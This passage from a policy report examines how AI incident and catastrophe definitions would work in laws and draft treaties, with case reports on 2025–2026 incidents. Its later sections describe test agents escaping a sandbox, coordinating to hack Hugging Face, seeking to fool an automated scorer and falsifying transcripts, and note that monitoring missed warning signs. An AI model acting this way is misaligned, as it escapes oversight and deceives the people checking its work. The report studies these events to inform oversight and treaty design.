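On a plain reading, SB 53 would probably not have required a report on any of the five incidents that the procedure escalated. The espionage operations, influence operations and fake images caused no known deaths or injuries of the required kind. People died in the cases of psychological harm, but a developer would say that its chatbot had been under control throughout. This suggests that a treaty body relying on such reports would learn little from them before a disaster. It does not prove that SB 53 fails at its own purpose, because the Act was aimed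 at larger and more physical dangers.

### Defining an incident by its precursors

A proposal that predates SB 53 would have defined incidents without requiring harm. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, written at Apollo Research, Ortega (2025) suggests that developers prepare a "national security case" before releasing an advanced system. This is a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable danger, with evidence for each claim. An incident is any event that weakens one of those claims.

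Suppose a company claims that its system cannot meaningfully help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to attack the power grid. After release, the company finds that the system is coaching someone through an attack on an electricity substation. The claim now looks false, so the company must notify a government agency within 24 hours, whether or not the attack has caused a power cut.

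Ortega takes as a model the way other dangerous industries treat near misses, where a failed safeguard is reportable in its own right. In 2024 a US nuclear operator had to notify its regulator because a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Genetic engineering laboratories must report a spill even if nobody was close to falling ill.

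Ortega considers the OECD's definition of a hazard too vague for this purpose. A developer might discover that its system will amplify an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. The developer's staff on duty may be unable to judge whether serious harm "could plausibly" follow, especially without a water expert on call. Checking the event against a claim written months earlier should be quicker.

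The proposal has weaknesses, most of which Ortega acknowledges. A company that makes fewer claims will have fewer incidents to report, so a regulator would have to review each case and insist on certain broad claims. He sets no standard of evidence for deciding that an event has weakened a claim. He also leaves out systems that a company uses only internally, and does not say who should report on models that anyone can download. Under a treaty, companies in different countries would write different claims, so the same event could be an incident in one country and not in another. The parties would need to agree on a minimum set of claims.

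Within those limits, the precursor test handles emergent behaviour and misuse well, since both can contradict a safety claim before they do damage. It is weaker on systemic interaction, because each company makes claims only about its own system, and a cascade between systems may not contradict any of those claims. The test also works only where somebody is monitoring the AI system. An unexplained blackout does not contradict a safety claim until an investigator links it to a model, so a treaty still needs a trigger based on damage for such cases.

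### Where one incident ends

Sidhu and colleagues found that the laws they reviewed define "serious incident" or "critical safety incident" but never "incident" alone. Definitions elsewhere differ on whether harm that nearly happened counts. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated", while the EU's definition requires actual harm. Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, which would help officials see patterns but would also give them more reports than they could handle.

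A treaty can work with several ways of classifying incidents, since a database can hold them all. Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions cause more serious friction, because a definition determines what people must do. A developer that operates in California, New York and the EU already has to check one event against two sets of wording and three timetables.

The least settled issue is how to count repeated failures. Sidhu and colleagues list among the open problems whether the same failure occurring many times is one incident or many. Suppose one escaped model attacks 30 hospitals over three months and two patients die at each. The 60 deaths meet SB 53's catastrophic threshold if the attacks count as one incident, but each attack falls far below it if they count separately. Neither the Act nor the amended New York law has a rule for choosing. The Commission's template also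 requires an end date without specifying whether an incident ends when engineers fix the system or when people stop suffering harm.

DORA's rule of grouping incidents by root cause would eventually allow the 30 hospital attacks to be counted together, but investigators might need the whole three months to establish that one model was behind them all. Until then, officials would have only visible similarities, such as a shared type of target, method or software supplier. A treaty could let them group incidents provisionally on that basis when issuing warnings, and separate them later if the causes turned out to differ.

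## Draft treaties: what proposals for advanced AI put within their scope

The laws in California, New York and the EU describe the harm that legislators feared. Most draft treaties on advanced AI instead regulate something that happens before any catastrophe and is easier to observe, usually the training of a very large model. A state can break such a treaty without anyone getting hurt, so proving a breach doesn't require establishing what caused a disaster or whether anyone intended it. But the treaty may not cover a catastrophe that comes about in some other way.

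The drafts come from researchers and campaigners rather than governments. They differ mainly in what they use instead of a definition. Some set a computing threshold, and one adds a presumption about the developer's intent. Others rely on a finding of risk or leave the details to later agreements.

### Counting operations instead of deaths

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can calculate the total, and a higher total usually means a more capable model. The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes two limits. States would prohibit developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using an AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold would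 have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments.

The preamble mentions a disaster "induced by advanced artificial intelligence", which the draft does not define. It also names two sources of danger, uncontrolled AI and human misuse, but none of the draft's duties depends on which one is involved. If inspectors found a model that had taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, they would need evidence about chips and computing time, which exists before any harm occurs, but would not need to know whether its makers were malicious or careless. The ban also covers armed forces, which many existing treaties and laws on disasters and AI leave out.

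*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) uses the same upper limit. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only with its approval and monitoring.

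Other proposals set very different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares several, including a treaty by Tolga Bilge, a certification scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues, and a plan by the campaign group PauseAI.

| Proposal or law | Special duties begin at | Ban begins at |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ |
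| Bilge | 10²³, and only in a joint international laboratory | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | None |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | None unless a model fails its safety checks |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | None |

California's computing threshold for a "frontier model" is at least a hundred times the limit above which a model would be illegal under either of the first two drafts. The thresholds differ because California wants reports from companies that build the largest models, while the drafts by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues are meant to stop anyone from building them.

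Even the same threshold can allow different amounts of computation, depending on how a treaty counts operations. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers usually train large models with shorter numbers, which are faster to process. Read literally, this definition would count no FLOP in a training run that used only 16-bit numbers. The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book of that name about the dangers of superintelligence, closes this gap. It counts either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher.

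Scher and colleagues would also bar anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit makes the limits on training much easier to enforce. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. A secret project at the banned scale would need many more chips, which inspectors would have a chance of finding.

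### How quickly a computing limit goes out of date

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without approval.

Progress can also come in jumps. The same research found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A jump of that size could make a treaty body's limits ineffective between annual reviews.

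Miotti accepts that the limits are "imperfect proxies" and would have the parties meet at least once a year in Geneva to revise them. Scholefield and colleagues discuss work by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who think computing thresholds may need revising every couple of months. Few treaties change that fast. The pandemic amendments to the International Health Regulations, for example, took effect more than a year after governments adopted them.

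Scher and colleagues would instead slow AI progress by banning research that makes general AI more capable or undermines monitoring. They acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that if a treaty limited only computing, continued research would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and nobody would want governments to monitor those. They expect the ban to affect few people, since only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills for such work. The draft exempts specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

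The research ban also brings back some of the vagueness that a numerical threshold was meant to remove. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to judge whether a paper on faster training also helps to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to detect banned research, and would limit medium-sized training runs to approved methods. A government could easily accuse a rival's scientists of forbidden research, and the scientists would struggle to disprove it.

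The amount of computing used in training is also only a rough guide to danger. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, count specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as advanced AI. A dangerous biology model could fall below the limits because specialized models can take far less computing to train than general ones. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training, which a limit on training doesn't capture. Scher and colleagues see early signs of a shift toward this method and warn that their plan could stop working if governments delay.

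Some of Miotti's other clauses do not depend on computing power. States would also have to prohibit human-level AI and "other forms of highly dangerous" AI, even if the system is small. But the draft's only test for human-level performance is doing well at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, so two governments could disagree about whether the treaty already banned a particular model.

### Presuming what a developer wants

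If Anyone Builds It describes catastrophe in its definition of artificial superintelligence, which covers any AI with enough superhuman ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is the most extreme effects threshold in any of the drafts, but it concerns what a system could do rather than something that has happened.

By itself, the definition would be of little use to an inspector, because nobody could safely test whether a system met it and developers would deny that theirs did. The definition also leaves out a system that could kill half of humanity but not all.

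The definition is workable because the parties must assume that anyone who develops AI above the treaty's limits without authorization is aiming for superintelligence. An investigator needs to prove only that the project exceeded the limits and was unauthorized. Under the bans on biological and chemical weapons, by contrast, investigators may have to infer a substance's purpose.

The presumption applies whatever the developer expected, so it covers accidents and emergent behaviour before they happen. It would also be unfair to some developers. If a drug company trained an unauthorized model slightly above the limit to search for antibiotics, the parties would have to assume that it was trying to build a system able to destroy humanity. The definitions include no way for the company to prove otherwise.

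The EU's AI Act contains a milder presumption. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the capabilities that create systemic risk, but the company may argue that its model is an exception. A treaty could similarly require an unauthorized project to stop while its owners make their case, and the other parties would still not have to prove intent.

The right to reply matters because the penalties could be severe. Scher and colleagues expect enforcement to start with diplomacy and sanctions, but states could escalate to "other means" of disrupting a project. If those means included sabotage or force, a mistaken presumption could start a conflict.

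Scher and colleagues also discuss the objection that their plan would help authoritarian governments, since it would track researchers and concentrate computing in monitored sites. They accept that officials could misuse these powers but think the current course is worse, because a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as protections. Their comparison assumes that superintelligence is close and that its owners could control it, so someone who doubts either assumption would have much less reason to accept the surveillance.

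### Harm from models that remain legal

The drafts differ over models that already exist. Miotti would ban the possession and use of anything above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would include most of today's leading systems. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and mainly restrict new training. Governments would find this easier to accept, but it leaves a large gap. In the invented case of the stolen model, neither the criminal's use of a permitted model to attack hospitals nor the security programs that spread the damage would have violated the agreement's limits on training.

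Scher and colleagues argue that the world must stop short of training any system that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. Once such a system exists, governments would also have to control how people use models, which would require more intrusive monitoring. They do not think better defences would be enough, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always take fewer resources to carry out than to stop.

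Existing models may be closer to becoming too dangerous than they were when the 2025 plan was written. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to reports cited by VOA. The incident was not a catastrophe, but the agents used an already trained system. A treaty based on the 2025 plan and adopted now would also need rules on use.

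Slow harm is the other large omission. Scher and colleagues think a halt would also reduce the risk of mass unemployment and of dangerous concentrations of power. It probably would, because future systems would be less capable than they otherwise would be, but businesses could keep replacing people with the systems they already have. Gradual disempowerment might take longer under the agreement, but it could happen without any training run violating a limit, and nothing would require states to act.

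Drafts based on computing also contain little about what to do once a disaster begins. Miotti's draft includes a hotline and requires states to report suspected violations, dangerous capabilities and "any other issue posing a threat to global security". An official could use that last clause to report a stolen model or a spreading blackout, whatever the cause. But the clause sets no deadline, and without a threshold the official would have to decide what counts as a global threat.

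### A finding of risk

After reviewing earlier proposals, Scholefield and colleagues suggest a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could build models above a computing threshold under supervision. Auditors would have to check each of these models, the developer's information security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

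The amount of computing therefore serves as a first filter, while the strictest measure depends on someone's judgement about a particular model. Nobody has to prove that harm has occurred or that a developer intended it. The treaty would cover misuse, because auditors can test whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, and because good security makes theft harder. It would also cover malfunctions, including loss of control. Scholefield and colleagues exclude systemic risks, such as damage to the labour market, because the proposals they reviewed do not directly apply to such risks. The treaty would also miss most systemic interaction, since auditors who examined each company's model separately could approve them all without foreseeing how the models would behave together.

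Test results are weak evidence because small changes in how testers phrase a question can greatly change a model's score, and testers can't anticipate every dangerous situation. The UK's AI safety institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model which can't answer questions about biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon with a model's help.

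If the tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. Under Righetti's approach, governments would need strong evidence of danger before a pause. Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove safety, as companies in other dangerous industries must. They admit that nobody can yet explain how an advanced model reaches its conclusions, so developers might instead have to show that the overall risk is below an agreed level. A treaty that used only the phrase "unacceptable risk" would not settle who has to prove what, and a company could keep training while governments argued.

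National institutes would also have a conflict of interest. An institute may be able to get full access only to models developed in its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. An American institute and its Chinese counterpart would then each decide whether to halt companies from their own country. China had no single official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although other researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. Unless the network could overrule the home government, as the head of WHO can when declaring an emergency, a government could protect its leading company by finding every risk acceptable.

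### Agreeing first and defining later

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general aims and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. The UN climate convention is the best-known example. Villalobos and Maas think an AI version could cover safety, research, technical standards and benefit sharing. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed one in 2024 with nine possible protocols, according to Scholefield and colleagues' review.

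This approach needs no proof of cause or intent at first, because the opening treaty might impose few specific duties. It can also cover every pathway. Slow economic harm, which drafts based on computing leave out, could have its own protocol, and states that disagreed about it could still join the rest. Negotiators could give each protocol its own definition of catastrophe, broad for warnings and narrow for compensation.

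Governments might sign the general part and never agree on anything else. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a mixed design, with strong duties from the start on matters where states already agree. The convention should also list the planned protocols and set dates for negotiating them. That would help, but a timetable can't force governments to agree, and a crisis might come before they have negotiated the warning protocol.

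Cass-Beggs and colleagues do include two thresholds, described in words rather than numbers. Only a joint international laboratory could develop a model above "tolerable" risk, and nobody could develop one above "unacceptable" risk until adequate safety and control measures existed. Thresholds described in words do not go out of date as computing limits do, but someone has to judge whether a model exceeds them, so this proposal would face the same disputes over evidence as the conditional treaty.

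Some researchers doubt that any treaty is realistic in the near future. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, also cited in the review, expect progress through non-binding agreements and declarations among different groups of states. Such agreements are quicker to make, and officials could use them to test a definition of an AI incident before putting it in a treaty. But they would be a poor basis for compulsory inspections or compensation.

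### The treaty that governments have adopted

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has adopted a framework convention on AI. Scholefield and colleagues call it the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. It takes effect after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members. A state that has signed but not ratified it isn't bound to apply it.

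The convention covers the whole life of an AI system, from design to retirement, where the system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whether through misuse, a fault or unexpected behaviour. Slow harm to democracy would count, so the convention is broader in that respect than any of the drafts based on computing. But it sets no effects threshold for catastrophe and no limit on computing, and it doesn't require states to warn each other of an AI emergency.

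It also leaves out much of what the drafters of the other treaties fear most:

- National defence is outside the convention.
- A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and the state's democratic institutions.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is outside it, unless testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law.
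- States must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but they have more freedom in how they deal with risks from other private companies.

If an agent escaped during a company's internal training and damaged a foreign hospital, a victim could argue that the testing exception applied because the test interfered with people's rights. If an intelligence agency had been running the agent, its government could claim the security exclusion, and other countries might have no way to check that claim. In the drafts by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues, the limits on training are meant to apply regardless of who does the training. Governments would probably find that much harder to accept, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

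UN member states have shown the same reluctance. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one led by the United States on safe and trustworthy systems and one led by China on helping poorer countries use the technology. The American resolution covers only non-military AI, and neither resolution creates a duty to report a catastrophe. Miotti notes that Secretary-General António Guterres supported an international AI organization like the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2023. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, member states committed to a more modest body, an independent scientific panel on AI. The panel could help governments agree on what is dangerous, but it could not order anyone to stop.

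China's broader proposals emphasize human control. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control and for tests that sort systems by level of risk. In 2025 China proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping, at the White House in September 2026, again called for development to stay "always under human control". These proposals do not define catastrophe, but they suggest that loss of control would be an easier subject to raise with Beijing than a ban on large models.

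### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The most concrete step between governments is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026. An earlier proposal came closer to a definition than the announcement did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed two kinds of warning before the summit, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which relays a Reuters report. Either government could warn the other if it detected a rogue AI actor anywhere in the world, or explain that one of its own autonomous systems had done something that might look like an attack.

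Either warning could be sent before anyone was hurt. The second is especially useful because it depends on how an event might look to the other side, which an official can judge quickly, rather than on why the system acted as it did. That warning would work only if the government knew the system was its own and was willing to admit it.

By 17 November, two months after those talks, neither government had publicly explained what counted as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had described alerts about a government's own models, but it isn't clear whether that includes private companies' models or models that anyone can download.

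The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for the emerging technologies the dialogue covers. Scher and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, which would exclude the agents that have caused incidents so far. Lawyers who copied the summit's wording into a treaty would have to define the term much more broadly.

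Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He described the agreement in two ways, saying that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. An automatic defence against a missile might fall under the first description but not the second. In the Chinese state news agency's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

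Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had warned about this kind of ambiguity before the September summit. He wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because otherwise each country could use the phrase to justify a different amount of autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution take part in an unofficial dialogue between US and Chinese experts. Jiang also proposed that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack the systems that command them. Those rules specify a forbidden action and a target, so they would be easier to apply than a general promise of control. After an attack, investigators would still need to determine whether a person had ordered it.

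On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. None of these public accounts mentions a draft treaty or a definition of an AI incident.

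Experience with older hotlines suggests that a definition would be worth having. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* points out that setting up a call on the two countries' defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, which is far too long for an incident that spreads as fast as software can. Chinese officials did not answer calls on another hotline after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an aircraft collision near Hainan in 2001. A written trigger could not force either government to answer, but it would make silence harder to defend because the other government could point to a specific duty to respond.

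Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled partly on the two countries' talks about safety at sea. Officials could work through examples and agree which ones deserved a call before trying to write a general definition. Paul Triolo, the technology specialist who spoke to VOA, adds that both governments would need to require their own companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. If Washington depended on reports with a deadline like SB 53's, its officials might have nothing to tell Beijing during the first two weeks.

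## Case reports: establishing the cause of AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

How soon a government would have anything to report depends on how quickly somebody can work out what happened. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how long that takes. All three were cases of unauthorized access to computer systems, and none came close to being a global catastrophe. But the people who dealt with them faced the questions that would follow a catastrophe: whether AI had contributed, by which pathway, and whose AI it was.

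### Three timelines

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool for espionage against about thirty organizations. It said it noticed the activity in mid-September, then spent about ten days mapping the campaign, closing accounts and warning victims. This was misuse, since people chose the targets. Anthropic knew from the start that its own AI was involved because it was monitoring its own service. Identifying the customers was harder. Anthropic expressed high confidence in the link to a state, but outsiders could not check the underlying account records.

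Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, discovered an attack on its systems before the developer of the AI responsible did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent system" and said that the company did not know which model had been used. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own, and it announced this the next day.

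The incident at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to become known. A Medicare portal was accessed in June 2026, but the access was not discovered until August and was reported to the Australian government in September.

| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | By mid-September 2025 | 11–13 July 2026 | June 2026 |
| Detection | Mid-September 2025, by Anthropic | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | August 2026 |
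| Finding that AI was involved | Mid-September 2025 | By 16 July | August 2026 or later |
| Identification of the developer | Mid-September 2025 | 20 July | August 2026 or later |
| Notice to the affected party | Within about ten days of detection | 20 July | September 2026 |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within about two days and concluded within five days that an AI system had carried it out. The developer was identified nine days after the first breach, a week after the attack ended. The first independent account of why the agents did it appeared on 26 August, 46 days after the breach began.

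Going by the months alone, the Medicare access went undiscovered for 32 to 91 days, and the government heard of it 63 to 121 days after it happened. Many reporting deadlines in AI laws start when a company discovers an incident. Such a deadline might have shortened the wait between discovery in August and notice to the government in September, but it could not have shortened the wait between the access in June and its discovery.

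Victims of the espionage campaign learned of it fairly quickly, while the public waited about two months. That order would suit a treaty if other governments also received an early warning. Governments that had to rely on the public announcement would have learned of the campaign long after Anthropic had closed the accounts.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents were supposed to work without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they got online on 8 July through a weakness in a server that supplied them with software. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and used them to begin breaking into the company's systems. They reached 41 of its servers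 and copied four private collections of code. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face timeline, according to which the only customer content they accessed was five datasets.

OpenAI was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which its own agents carried out. The day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact a day earlier, to 16 July.

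OpenAI found the cause of the Hugging Face break-in while responding to a different incident. On 19 July, an alert reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, which other agents were attacking during a separate test. Responders searched files that agents had stored on an outside account and found Hugging Face credentials. When they called Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled, the company had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server.

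Each company held part of the evidence, and matching the parts depended on a phone call about something else. OpenAI might have taken much longer to look without the new attack on its own systems. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI had been warned. OpenAI's own dates are consistent with this account.

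There had been earlier chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes how many of these the company missed:

- On 26 May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have, and noticed agents leaving messages for one another.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
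- On 5 July, after the software server had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the server and fixed the weakness they had found, and tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication at the time. It also says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is judging its own new monitoring system with hindsight, but its claim suggests that the signs were visible in the records.

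None of these events had yet harmed an outsider, so a rule that required harm would have missed all of them. Ortega's proposal defines an incident as anything that weakens a developer's safety claims. Under that definition, the discovery on 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face, would probably have been reportable, because a claim that test agents could not take over the systems around them would have been false.

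### Misuse, accident, emergent behaviour or interaction

For five days the only public account pointed to misuse. Hugging Face described an attacker bound by no usage policy and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It suggested that the attacker might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards or used one that anyone could download. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A treaty limited to misuse would have seemed to apply on 16 July but not on 21 July, although the damage had not changed.

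Once misuse is set aside, the evidence supports all three of the remaining pathways.

The argument that the attack was an accident rests on how OpenAI built and ran the test. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it had connected thousands of supposedly separate agents to one shared server. It had also included some impossible tasks by mistake. In OpenAI's version, 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22 percent, were ones no model had solved, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its commercial products could cut the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. If that result holds, a different set-up might have prevented the attack.

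It was also emergent behaviour. Nobody told the agents to contact one another or to attack a company, and OpenAI's engineers had not foreseen the result. But the behaviour had causes in their training process. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that earlier versions had sometimes been rewarded for cheating or for probing systems outside their task, and that such probing became more common during one training run. A critic can call those rewards an error in building the system, which makes it harder to draw a sharp line between emergent behaviour and accident.

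The evidence for systemic interaction comes mainly from an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 percent soon joined in.

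Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, but they say they would need further experiments to judge how hard those milestones were. They also report that the agents got in one another's way.

OpenAI describes a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. This account of how the causes combined seems right. The claim that the combination was rare is more doubtful, because OpenAI has an obvious interest in making it. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

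OpenAI restricted network access, began changing how it trains models, and expanded its monitoring of what agents write as they reason. It did not have to choose a pathway before taking these steps.

### Who held the evidence

Hugging Face could establish a great deal without OpenAI's help. It recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from its own logs and from records the agents had left on an outside computer. It first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used a model running on its own machines. The company says this analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A hospital or a small ministry would probably not have such a model ready.

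These records showed what the attacker had done and that it was almost certainly software, but not which model it was, who was running it or what instructions it had. That information was in OpenAI's files. In the espionage case, too, the most direct evidence of what the attackers asked the AI to do was in Anthropic's records of their accounts.

Access to the developer's records also changed the account of the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues, who could read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, concluded that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents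 had worked out how to produce the hidden codes for all their tasks, but they assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any code they had obtained in the wrong way.

OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. The attack therefore depended partly on a mistaken assumption, which nobody could have discovered from the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI's report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. In all three accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and the remaining dispute probably matters little to Hugging Face. But a similar dispute over whether an agent was spying or preparing an attack could matter a great deal in a crisis between states.

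The outside investigators depended on OpenAI at nearly every stage. They spent six days at its offices between late July and mid-August. OpenAI set the period they could examine, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where their report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they chose some of their wording partly because they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators.

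The investigators initially had about 285 transcripts, which record what individual agents did and wrote. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196, and they substantially revised their findings. Treaty inspectors would need the right to request additional evidence in this way, since the first batch may be misleading even when a company is cooperating.

Measures to contain the agents also limited the evidence. As a sensible precaution, OpenAI had locked away the main model involved, so the investigators could not rerun it under different conditions to test their explanations. A treaty could allow for both containment and investigation by requiring the developer to keep a sealed copy that inspectors could test in a secure place.

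Even complete records might have been partly false. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not human investigators. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the false results in the transcripts it handed over, unless the logs and the transcripts are different records.

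There was also far too much material for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to search it. The agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. A treaty body that expected to investigate incidents of this size would need analysis tools from more than one developer, and ideally none from the company under investigation.

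### Which AI did it?

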